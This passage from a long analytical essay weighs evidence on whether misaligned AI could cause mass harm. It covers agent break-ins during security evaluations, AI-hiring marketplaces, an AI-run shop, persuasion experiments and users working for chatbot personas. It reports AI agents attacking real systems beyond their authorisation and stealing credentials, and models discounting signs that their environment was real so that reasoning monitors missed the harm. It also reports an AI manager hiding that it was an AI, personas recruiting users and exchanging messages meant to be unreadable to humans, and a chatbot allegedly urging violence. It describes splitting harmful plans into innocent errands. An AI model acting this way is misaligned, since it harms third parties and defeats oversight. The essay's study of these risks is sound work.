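The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from a tool OpenAI uses to monitor its security. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly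 to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials, but that the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

Anthropic then searched its own test records and eventually disclosed four incidents. In each, it had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three:

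- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of data. Anthropic later added that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
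- An internal research model broke into one company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

None of these five break-ins caused physical damage. The agents reached servers, passwords and data, and none of the companies reported an agent gaining control of breakers, valves or pumps. An agent that can steal credentials has one of the skills needed to attack a utility, but the Ukraine attackers also had to learn how each company ran its grid.

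The break-ins also show a weakness in manual recovery, which people can begin only once they know something is wrong. A blackout is obvious, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat its surroundings as simulated.

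Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September it revised that view after finding that the models had played down evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic recreated such a test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt to hide what the models had done. The incidents are therefore good evidence that AI agents can do unauthorised damage, but not that they have tried to take over.

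### Stealing money and spending it

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and that the attackers needed no AI for the other steps. The theft shows how much people can steal through computers, but it is weak evidence of what an AI could steal alone.

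AI systems have so far done this only on a tiny scale. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its models had used a crypto wallet without permission. Anthropic reports that in the Mythos 5 incident, the model was seeking a phone number to register an email address. It tried several ways to get money for the number, failed, and found a free email service instead.

An AI with billions of dollars could rent servers, order equipment and pay people to work for it. But Lee imagined an AI with a trillion dollars, more than 150 times as much as $6.3 billion, and thought permits and suspicious workers would still stop it. Stolen money is more useful to a government like North Korea's, which already has an army and weapons factories, than to a thief who would have to build them.

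Victims and governments can also take money back. Colonial paid its attackers 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million at the time, and within a month the US Department of Justice had recovered 63.7, or 85 percent. Bitcoin transfers appear on a public ledger, so investigators can often follow them, and an exchange can freeze coins that arrive in an account it controls. But no bank can cancel a completed transfer, and Senator Rob Portman warned at the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee hearing that the department could not always recover ransoms. Even if investigators recovered 85 percent of the Binance money, the thieves would keep nearly a billion dollars.

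Stock exchanges have more power to reverse transactions. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, US share indices that were already down for the day fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The official report by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission describes how, in an already nervous market, an automated program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts helped set off the fall. Some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000. A five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the decline. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those just before the crash.

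They could do this because the trades were still entries in records that they controlled. A transaction is much harder to reverse once someone has spent the money on a building full of servers, because cancelling the payment does not remove the servers. As with a blackout, the outcome depends on speed, and an AI that spent stolen money within minutes would leave investigators little time to freeze it.

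### Which outcome the record supports

These cases are only partial evidence that mass harm is possible. They show that an attacker can remotely cut power and probably break machines, which makes it more plausible that AI could contribute to a civilization-scale catastrophe. None of them came close to one. The quick recoveries are encouraging, but repairing a few substations while the rest of the country has power is weak evidence that people could recover from a disaster that stopped everything at once.

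These attacks offer almost no evidence that AI could permanently disempower humans. The Ukraine attackers lost control of the substations as soon as crews arrived and switched them to manual operation. To keep control, the attackers would have needed people or machines on site to keep the crews out.

Extinction is even further from anything these attacks have done. A permanent worldwide blackout could kill enormous numbers of people, especially in cities that depend on pumped water and delivered food. But hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and an attack on the grid would not by itself kill them all.

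## AI systems that hire people: RentAHuman and Andon Market

In a 2023 safety test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight.

In 2026, two San Francisco startups let AI systems hire people. RentAHuman runs an online marketplace where AI agents can pay strangers to do single tasks, and Andon Labs opened a shop with an AI manager and human employees. The hackers who attacked Ukraine's grid had nobody at the substations when the repair crews arrived. An AI that can hire people might be able to send someone there, if it could find a person willing to do the job.

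### How an AI agent hires someone

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman on February 1, 2026, after a day and a half of programming, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. People who want work list their skills and hourly rates. An AI agent can search these profiles or post a "bounty", a public listing that states the task, the pay and the number of people wanted. Agents use the site through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside software, or through an API, an interface for other programs. People can also post tasks on the website.

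Workers then apply. On its home page, RentAHuman invites clients to choose someone themselves or "let your AI agent make the match". The platform holds the payment in escrow, so the worker knows the money is there. After doing the task, the worker sends proof, such as a photograph, and the platform releases the money once the client or its agent approves the work.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) reproduces a typical early listing, in which an agent tried to hire someone to meet "my human David" with a cold Pepsi at the door of a Barcelona club at exactly 19:30.

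An agent also needs a way to pay. Krook points out that a user has to give it card details or a login, so somebody has normally agreed to fund the hiring. A misaligned AI would have to misuse money it already controls, earn some or steal it, though it would not need much for errands.

### What the first listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on February 20, 2026, and used the platform's account identifiers to work out how each was posted. About a third (99) came through programmatic channels (MCP or the API), and the other 204 came through the website.

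Some of the programmatic accounts behaved much like software. One posted 20 listings under three names, with a median gap of 28 seconds between posts. Another hired people to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to an address that works only for a program running on the poster's own computer. But a person may still be involved in a programmatic post, either by writing the script or by approving what an agent drafts. The count can also be too low, because an agent that operates a web browser looks like an ordinary user.

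Workers had no reliable way to tell which listings were programmatic. The platform's data listed the poster as "human" in 300 of the 303 listings, including at least 96 of the 99 programmatic ones.

The median price was $25 per worker, and 14 listings required someone on site, although the paper also gives the on-site share as 8.3 percent, which would be 25 listings. Either way, most of the work was online, so the median is not a good guide to the price of physical work. One physical task was to photograph a glacier and attach the location data, for an offered price of $10. Another was to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person.

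Two researchers independently judged whether each listing posed a security risk. They disagreed on only 24 listings, and their agreement score was 0.86, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They found listings for fraudulent accounts, fake social-media followers, reconnaissance and help getting past login checks. One client offered $60 an hour for an engineer to attend job interviews and daily meetings under someone else's professional profile.

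The 303 listings had room for 12,049 workers, but few of those places were filled. One table in the paper gives the share filled as 0.8 percent, while the text reports 295 filled places, or 2.4 percent. Nine listings, mostly for social-media campaigns, accounted for 194 of the 295. The paper also gives two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953, both far higher than the number of places filled. One of the researchers applied for a job that required following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but was neither accepted nor paid.

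The sample covers about two weeks, and 57 percent of the listings date from February 5 to 9, when the site was new. Early users may have been trying out a much-publicised website, so the proportions could be quite different in a mature market.

### The search for completed jobs

*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined a later snapshot of 779 task listings from May 31, all but one from RentAHuman. Just under half asked for physical action, and clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779. The snapshot adds detail about the listings but not about the work itself.

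Only 72 of the 779 listings, or 9 percent, carried a label identifying the client as an agent or bot. The labels come from users or the platform and nobody can verify them, so the low share doesn't necessarily mean agents had become less active since February, when a third of posts were programmatic. Three quarters of the agent-labelled listings asked for physical action, compared with 45 percent of those labelled human. This difference would be expected if agents mainly hire people for physical work, but the 72 listings came from 20 account names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork. YeckehZaare treats the difference as a hypothesis.

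He also checked two rival marketplaces. One had a single listing and the other had none.

RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles on its home page but doesn't say how many jobs have been completed. Its investor Y Combinator mentions data collection and an AI-managed laundromat in its website entry, *RentAHuman*, but gives no count either. A profile is weak evidence that someone is working through the site. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) was written by a lawyer who signed up mostly out of curiosity. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

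The best evidence that anyone finishes these jobs is anecdotal. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes two completed jobs. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for spending two hours holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The client was a human artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of City Hall for ten minutes and filming it. The listing did not explain why. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that people who run or use agents still post most of the listings.

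The Porto job was minor, but it shows that a person will do a physical task in public for a client who gives no reason. It is poor evidence of what the same person would do if the task looked risky.

### What Luna decided at Andon Market

Andon Labs studies how AI systems behave in real businesses. In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, with an AI agent called Luna as its manager. The founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, signed a three-year lease and gave Luna a corporate credit card and the job of opening a store, according to Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. AI Directory reports that Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had a phone, email, internet access and security cameras. Its budget was $100,000, according to de Boer's *An AI Bot Is Actually Running a Retail Store in San Francisco*.

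Luna chose the type of shop, the stock, the prices, the opening hours and the decor. It commissioned a mural and found painters on Yelp. It also advertised on the job site Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and picked two full-time employees for steady physical work. It chose not to tell some candidates that it was an AI when it judged that disclosing it would hurt its chances of hiring them, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*.

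People still had to do a good deal, and some of it was legal work.

| | Luna | People |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Decided how to use the space | The founders signed the lease |
| Fitting out | Found and instructed contractors | Contractors did the painting and furniture |
| Staff | Advertised, interviewed and chose | Andon Labs is the legal employer and guarantees the pay |
| Daily trade | Set stock, prices and hours | Attendants greet customers and restock shelves |
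| First dismissal | Gave warnings and recommended it | Humans reviewed the decision and carried it out |

Luna introduces itself as the store's owner on an archived home page for Andon Market. The claim is marketing, since the founders hold the lease and their company employs the staff. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon Labs's promise that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now."

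The legal steps took very little human effort compared with the rest. A misaligned AI could not sign a lease, because the law does not treat it as a person, but one cooperative or deceived company director could sign for it. Andon Market's founders are a much better safeguard than such a director would be, because they know which AI is running the shop, watch for bad behaviour, and can close the shop at any time.

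### Mistakes and losses

On the shop's second day, Luna forgot to schedule any staff, according to de Boer. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had written an attendance policy and then forgotten it. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, links the episode to the general difficulty AI agents have in acting unless someone prompts them.

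In Andon Labs' *On Running a Real Business*, written 13 days after the start, Luna describes growing revenue, consignment deals with local artists and a new book club. By September, however, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), about a visit by the news site SFGATE, included the words "No Customers" and "Losing Money Fast". Schäfer also reports losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but adds that the employees are satisfied.

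Andon Labs's second venture, a Stockholm café managed by an AI called Mona, has done no better. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI costs at least as much as the café takes in.

The shop's poor sales are weak evidence against Karnofsky's claim that AI systems could earn money, because he had in mind engineers, scientists and traders rather than shopkeepers. Andon Labs also says the shop is an experiment and that it doesn't expect to profit from it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. If he is right, customers and employees may be playing along with a stunt, and we can learn less from their cooperation about how people would treat an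 AI boss in an ordinary business.

The mistakes are more informative than the losses. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026), which recounts Andon Labs's post, reports that the AI, Mona, ordered 120 eggs in its first week for a café with no stove. It suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

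An AI that manages remotely depends on workers to tell it what is in the room, so they act as an informal check. But the workers in Stockholm noticed incompetence, and they would not have put a sensible order on the shelf even if it served a harmful purpose.

### Plans made of harmless errands

A planner can exploit this by giving each worker a task that makes sense on its own. Krook describes a user who gets an AI agent to organise a terrorist attack. The agent divides the preparations into errands, such as hiring storage space and buying tickets to a sporting event, and gives each to a different person. Every errand is legal, so a worker who knows about only one sees nothing criminal.

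Mehta and Deshkumar sketch a similar arrangement for fraud, in which one person creates verified accounts, another uses them in professional settings, and the two never hear of each other. Lee's doubts about loyal co-conspirators and estimates of how likely a secret is to leak don't apply to these workers, because they have no secret to keep.

Even a suspicious task might find someone willing to do it. The median listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample attracted 29 applications. Suppose nine in ten applicants would refuse a job once they read the details, and that they decide independently. The chance that all 29 refuse is 0.9^29, or about 5 percent. One person's refusal is therefore unlikely to stop a task when many others want the work. Refusals could still lead to a warning, since the agent would have to approach ten people on average to get one acceptance, and the nine who refused could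 all report the task. If the task looks ordinary, nobody has a reason to refuse or report it.

Some applicants on RentAHuman seemed willing to take work that had no innocent explanation. One listing offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar describe it as textbook recruitment of money launderers. A request for help with one-time passcodes drew 79 applications. Applying is easy, and some of these people may have backed out later, but small payments do seem able to attract people to openly dubious work.

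Splitting a plan among several workers adds risk, because each one can arrive late, misunderstand or cheat. If a plan has 20 tasks and each succeeds 95 percent of the time, all 20 succeed only about 36 percent of the time. An agent that could check every result and hire one replacement whenever a task failed would raise this to about 95 percent. Checking is hard for an AI that cannot visit the site, because it has to rely on photographs and other proof from the person it is checking. The 120 eggs show how much a remote manager can miss about a room.

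The last step may also be impossible to disguise. In another of Krook's examples, an agent hires people to rent a van, drive it somewhere and teach the agent's user to pick locks, and the user then robs a bank himself. Hired strangers can do the preparation without knowing its purpose, but somebody who walks into a bank with a gun understands what he is doing. No one has to carry out the final act knowingly if it looks harmless, or if software can perform it by sending a command to an industrial control system.

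Each worker sees only one task, but the company running the marketplace may see them all. Mehta and Deshkumar used the platform's identifiers to tell that one account had posted 20 listings under three names. A company or police force with payment records and messages could learn much more. A careful planner would make this harder by spreading the tasks across several accounts and platforms.

Filters that look at one listing at a time are a weaker defence. Mehta and Deshkumar tested seven simple rules, such as flagging any listing that moved payment or contact off the platform. The rules caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. But Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after studying the same 303 listings used in the test, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. The rules would also miss a well-designed errand, because its wording would contain nothing suspicious.

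### Who answers for a crime that an AI organised

The law has long dealt with people who use others to commit crimes without their knowledge. Krook, who writes mainly about UK law, cites the case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, although he had not given the child the apple himself. It did not convict his wife, because she didn't know about the poison. English law calls someone in her position an innocent agent and treats the person who used them as the culprit.

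This works when there is a guilty person behind the act. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money" and later finds that it has set up an illegal pyramid scheme and hired people to register the company and organise the meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the agent has neither legal personhood nor, in law, a guilty mind. If the hired people didn't know what they were part of, it is possible that nobody is criminally liable.

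Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired workers would be liable in each of five such scenarios. Of these 20 outcomes, he finds clear liability in one, where a user deliberately has an agent commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on negligence or on what the party knew or intended. He finds no liability in the remaining nine, but five of those concern the AI agent itself, which current law could not convict in any scenario. Including them makes the gap look larger than it is. The problem is the smaller set of cases in which the user, the developer and the workers all have a defence.

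Hired workers cannot count on escaping blame. A court may treat someone who suspects a crime and avoids asking questions as if he knew. If the client is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can identify, and Krook expects that the police would have a strong incentive to find a way to hold him responsible. The situation is simpler when workers have a formal employer. If Luna gave an employee an unlawful instruction, the employee could complain to Andon Labs, and a court would know which company to question.

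To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or negligence, for users and workers where the risk is common knowledge. He proposes the same for developers whose agents cause systemic harm. He also expects that courts may require workers to take reasonable care when following an AI's instructions.

A duty to ask questions would give workers a reason to refuse jobs with no stated purpose, restoring a safeguard that is lost when a plan is split among them. But it seems harsh to prosecute someone over a €9 walk, particularly when the platform does not reliably reveal whether the client is an AI. Putting the duty on marketplaces would probably do more good, because they can see more of the plan and could verify who is paying.

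Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the potential harm grows. Fear of prosecution can make a company more careful about the agents it releases, and can help prevent frauds and perhaps attacks that would kill many people. But it does not deter a misaligned AI that expects to put itself beyond the reach of courts.

### From errands to skilled and dangerous work

Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that RentAHuman's jobs are basic because the company is focusing on "tasks anyone can do". Clients also post skilled work, including photography, security audits and software testing. These listings and Luna's hiring of painters suggest that skill alone is not much of an obstacle, since a customer can hire a skilled stranger for an ordinary job without meeting them.

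Skilled workers tend to need more information, though, which limits how well a planner can hide the purpose of the work. A painter only needs to know the colour and the wall, but an engineer designing a pressure vessel has to ask what it will hold, and may notice if the answer makes no sense.

Licensed work also involves other people. An electrician who connects a large building to the grid could lose their licence, and usually has to satisfy the utility and an inspector. But the inspector checks whether the wiring is safe and has no reason to ask what the tenant's computers are running, so a warehouse full of servers could pass even if a weapons factory could not.

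Outsiders can't easily direct work in a supervised workplace. A power plant operator takes instructions from his employer, and if a stranger online offered him $25 to turn a valve, he would know it was wrong to accept. But if the employer has handed its scheduling and maintenance system to an AI, the instruction arrives through the proper channel with the usual paperwork, like the technician's work order in the data centre. For the most sensitive equipment, an AI would gain more from the authority that companies delegate to it than from hiring strangers through a marketplace.

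Dangerous work is harder to pass off as routine. People who handle toxic or explosive materials need training and protective equipment, and they have a personal interest in knowing what the materials are. An AI could lie to them about the hazard, but the lie might get them injured and draw investigators. The evidence from RentAHuman and Andon Market comes from shop work, sign-holding and errands, so it doesn't show what would happen in a laboratory or a chemical plant.

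The job at the substation is even harder, because someone hired to stand at the gate would soon meet a repair crew and learn from them that the city had no power. Like the electrician who discovers whose servers he maintains, he would then have to leave or become a knowing accomplice. The evidence from RentAHuman and Andon Market is therefore relevant mainly to mass harm. An AI could not use $25 errands to hold off a repair crew, or to supply the standing workforce it would need to keep its machines running for decades.

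## What experiments show about AI persuasion, and whether it wins accomplices

Money might keep some hired workers on a job after they learned its real purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that persuasion could also give an AI power over people. They accept that until robots are as common and dexterous as humans, a rogue AI would need people to act in the physical world and human industry to supply its energy and hardware. But they think an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion could still greatly influence world affairs, much as an intelligent adult can talk a child into doing something that is bad for the child.

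Lee doubts that an AI could inspire lasting loyalty. There was little direct evidence either way when he wrote in 2023, and most of the useful experiments date from 2026.

### Four things an AI might need from a person

Some requests are much harder to grant than others, and success with an easy one is weak evidence about a hard one.

| What the AI needs | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
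| A changed opinion | A voter comes to support looser rules on data centres | Randomised experiments |
| A single payment or act | Someone makes a donation or signs a petition | Randomised experiments with small stakes |
| Sustained secret work | An accomplice runs a server building for two years and tells nobody | No experiments, but some users have worked for chatbots in public |
| Obedience at serious personal cost | Someone risks prison, injury or death | No experiments, but a lawsuit alleges one case |

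Ethics committees would probably not let researchers recruit people into a real conspiracy or ask them to make dangerous sacrifices, so the evidence on loyalty comes from what chatbot users have done outside experiments.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change people's opinions. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and rated the position again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

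| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After accounting for chance, no individual human persuader in these experiments did better than the AI average.

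The AI outperformed the debaters largely because it wrote more, and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, this number closely predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

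It is impressive that an AI can match a coached debating champion, and beat one when allowed to type faster, but this is still far from an adult's power over a child. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An accomplice who had to keep a secret for years would probably need many more conversations, and nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

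The experiment also left Lee's reasons for doubt largely untested, because all the persuaders were strangers using text, not old friends talking in person.

### From opinions to small acts

To test behaviour, the same researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After talking with a canvasser or an AI, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1, and neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

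In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested AI persuasion with eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. They counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. Conversations with AI, which averaged seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

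These are large effects on small requests. The same experiments had one measure of effort: participants could click a screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation behind the petition. The AI got them to click only 2.3 more times on average, and that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

Success at changing opinions did not predict success at getting people to act. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign a petition. Opinions moved most among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with it. An AI might therefore recruit more helpers by finding people who already share its goals than by converting opponents.

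Weakening a commitment may also be easier for an AI than building one. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could increase it. If the same holds outside politics, an AI might more easily make a guard doubt his employer than make him devoted to the AI.

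### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An AI that openly argued for its own interests would attract attention, so it might try to influence people without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this kind of influence on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot that the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

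The researchers treated answers to a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as votes. Eight weeks of hidden argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95 percent confidence interval from -1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on this question could be zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the hidden effect was barely statistically significant and about a tenth as large as the open one.

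Much of the problem was lack of opportunity, since the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten people in the group never came across the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. A passing mention was also less persuasive than a full discussion. Among people the hidden argument reached, its estimated effect was about a fifth of the open conversation's.

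The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. Among people with whom the AI had an opening to raise the subject within a day of that survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was about two fifths of the open conversation's. This estimate is rough because these people were not a random group, but it suggests that the effect of hidden arguments fades over time, which explains part of the gap.

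The result suggests that it would be hard for an AI to shift a whole electorate secretly. Participants noticed even the restrained version. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Raising the subject more often or arguing harder would make the effort easier to notice. Outside auditors could also ask a chatbot the same questions regularly and look for changes in its answers.

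However, a chatbot with a hidden motive can change opinions when the user is already discussing the relevant subject. During the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues also paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly instructed some copies to present social media more positively. This moved opinions nearly half as much as the open conversation about basic income did, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. An AI has the same kind of opportunity when someone asks it for advice about a decision.

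The experiment is weaker evidence about recruiting accomplices, because the chatbot was trying to influence its users without any of them realising. A recruiter can make its case to one person at length and in private, as long as that person tells nobody else.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

None of these experiments gave participants much reason to care what happened to the AI. But many users of GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024, cared a great deal about it. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days.

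*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from 381 accounts during the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend or companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend".

The campaigners became more organised after OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. The #keep4o movement called itself a global coalition in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), and a petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), asked OpenAI to make the model open-source. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions. PiunikaWeb (2026) described plans for street protests at OpenAI's offices.

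OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

There is no good evidence that the model asked for any of this. Lai analysed public posts, and so did Wu (2026), who collected 61,846 of them up to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Public posts can't establish what GPT-4o said in private conversations, but users had their own reasons to protest. They missed a companion, had built their work around the model, or resented losing the choice. OpenAI (2026) says it restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style.

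The campaign still matters for control. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Wu records that an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped it would die soon. At least one person at the company therefore thought there was a safety reason to remove it. Users' affection helped delay the removal by about six months, and this did not require the model to plan anything.

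But the delay did OpenAI little harm, and the company kept the power to end it. Posting, signing petitions and even demonstrating are public acts that require modest sacrifices. The campaigners did not have to hide anything from their friends, and they were asking the model's owner to reverse its decision, not trying to stop it by force.

### Users who work for a chatbot persona

In another set of cases from 2025, the chatbot does often seem to have asked for help. *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay based on a search of hundreds of Reddit accounts, describes users who came to believe that they had "awakened" a conscious character, or persona, in a chatbot, usually GPT-4o. Many then began to act for this persona by posting its manifestos, campaigning for AI rights, founding online forums, and spreading prompts designed to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved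 a description of the persona so that they could recreate it in another company's model, and the AI often seems to have suggested this.

CivAI's *Parasitic AI* reports that personas began to organise a project of this kind in about 30 percent of cases. Those cases cover only users who had already developed such a persona, so the figure does not show how common these personas are among chatbot users in general.

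These users come closer than the petition signers to sustained work for an AI. Some kept posting for months, largely undeterred when moderators removed their posts. But nearly all of the work was done publicly online and required few skills. A few users helped personas exchange messages meant to be unreadable to humans, but it is unclear whether the messages worked. Some personas also wrote plans for replacing the present civilization, though the essay describes these plans as very silly so far.

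It is also hard to tell whether the users or the personas were leading. In the few transcripts that the essay's author found, users had often started with a prompt meant to awaken a persona, so they may have been looking for one. A persona can also spread without intending to. *Persona parasitology*, an online discussion, distinguishes a persona's aims from the features that help it spread. A persona that happens to make people share it will become more common than one that doesn't.

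*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a far graver case. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man going through a divorce, came to believe that Google's chatbot Gemini was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. In September 2025, Gavalas went to the area with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. The Miami Herald reports that the alleged missions were meant to seize a synthetic body for the chatbot.

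Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that the chatbot had told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline.

If the allegations are true, a man risked his life and freedom when a chatbot asked him to. This is the closest evidence that someone would obey an AI at serious personal risk. But he was in a severe personal crisis, and the mission depended on a truck that never came. A real plan would need people who could do the work competently without being noticed, often more than once.

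Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, so even very rare devotion to an AI could matter. If one in a million of 300 million users would take a serious risk for an AI, that would be 300 people worldwide. They might be enough for an attack that causes mass harm if some of them had the right skills or access, but they would be far too few to run a power grid, even if they all lived in the same country.

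### Persuading a few powerful people

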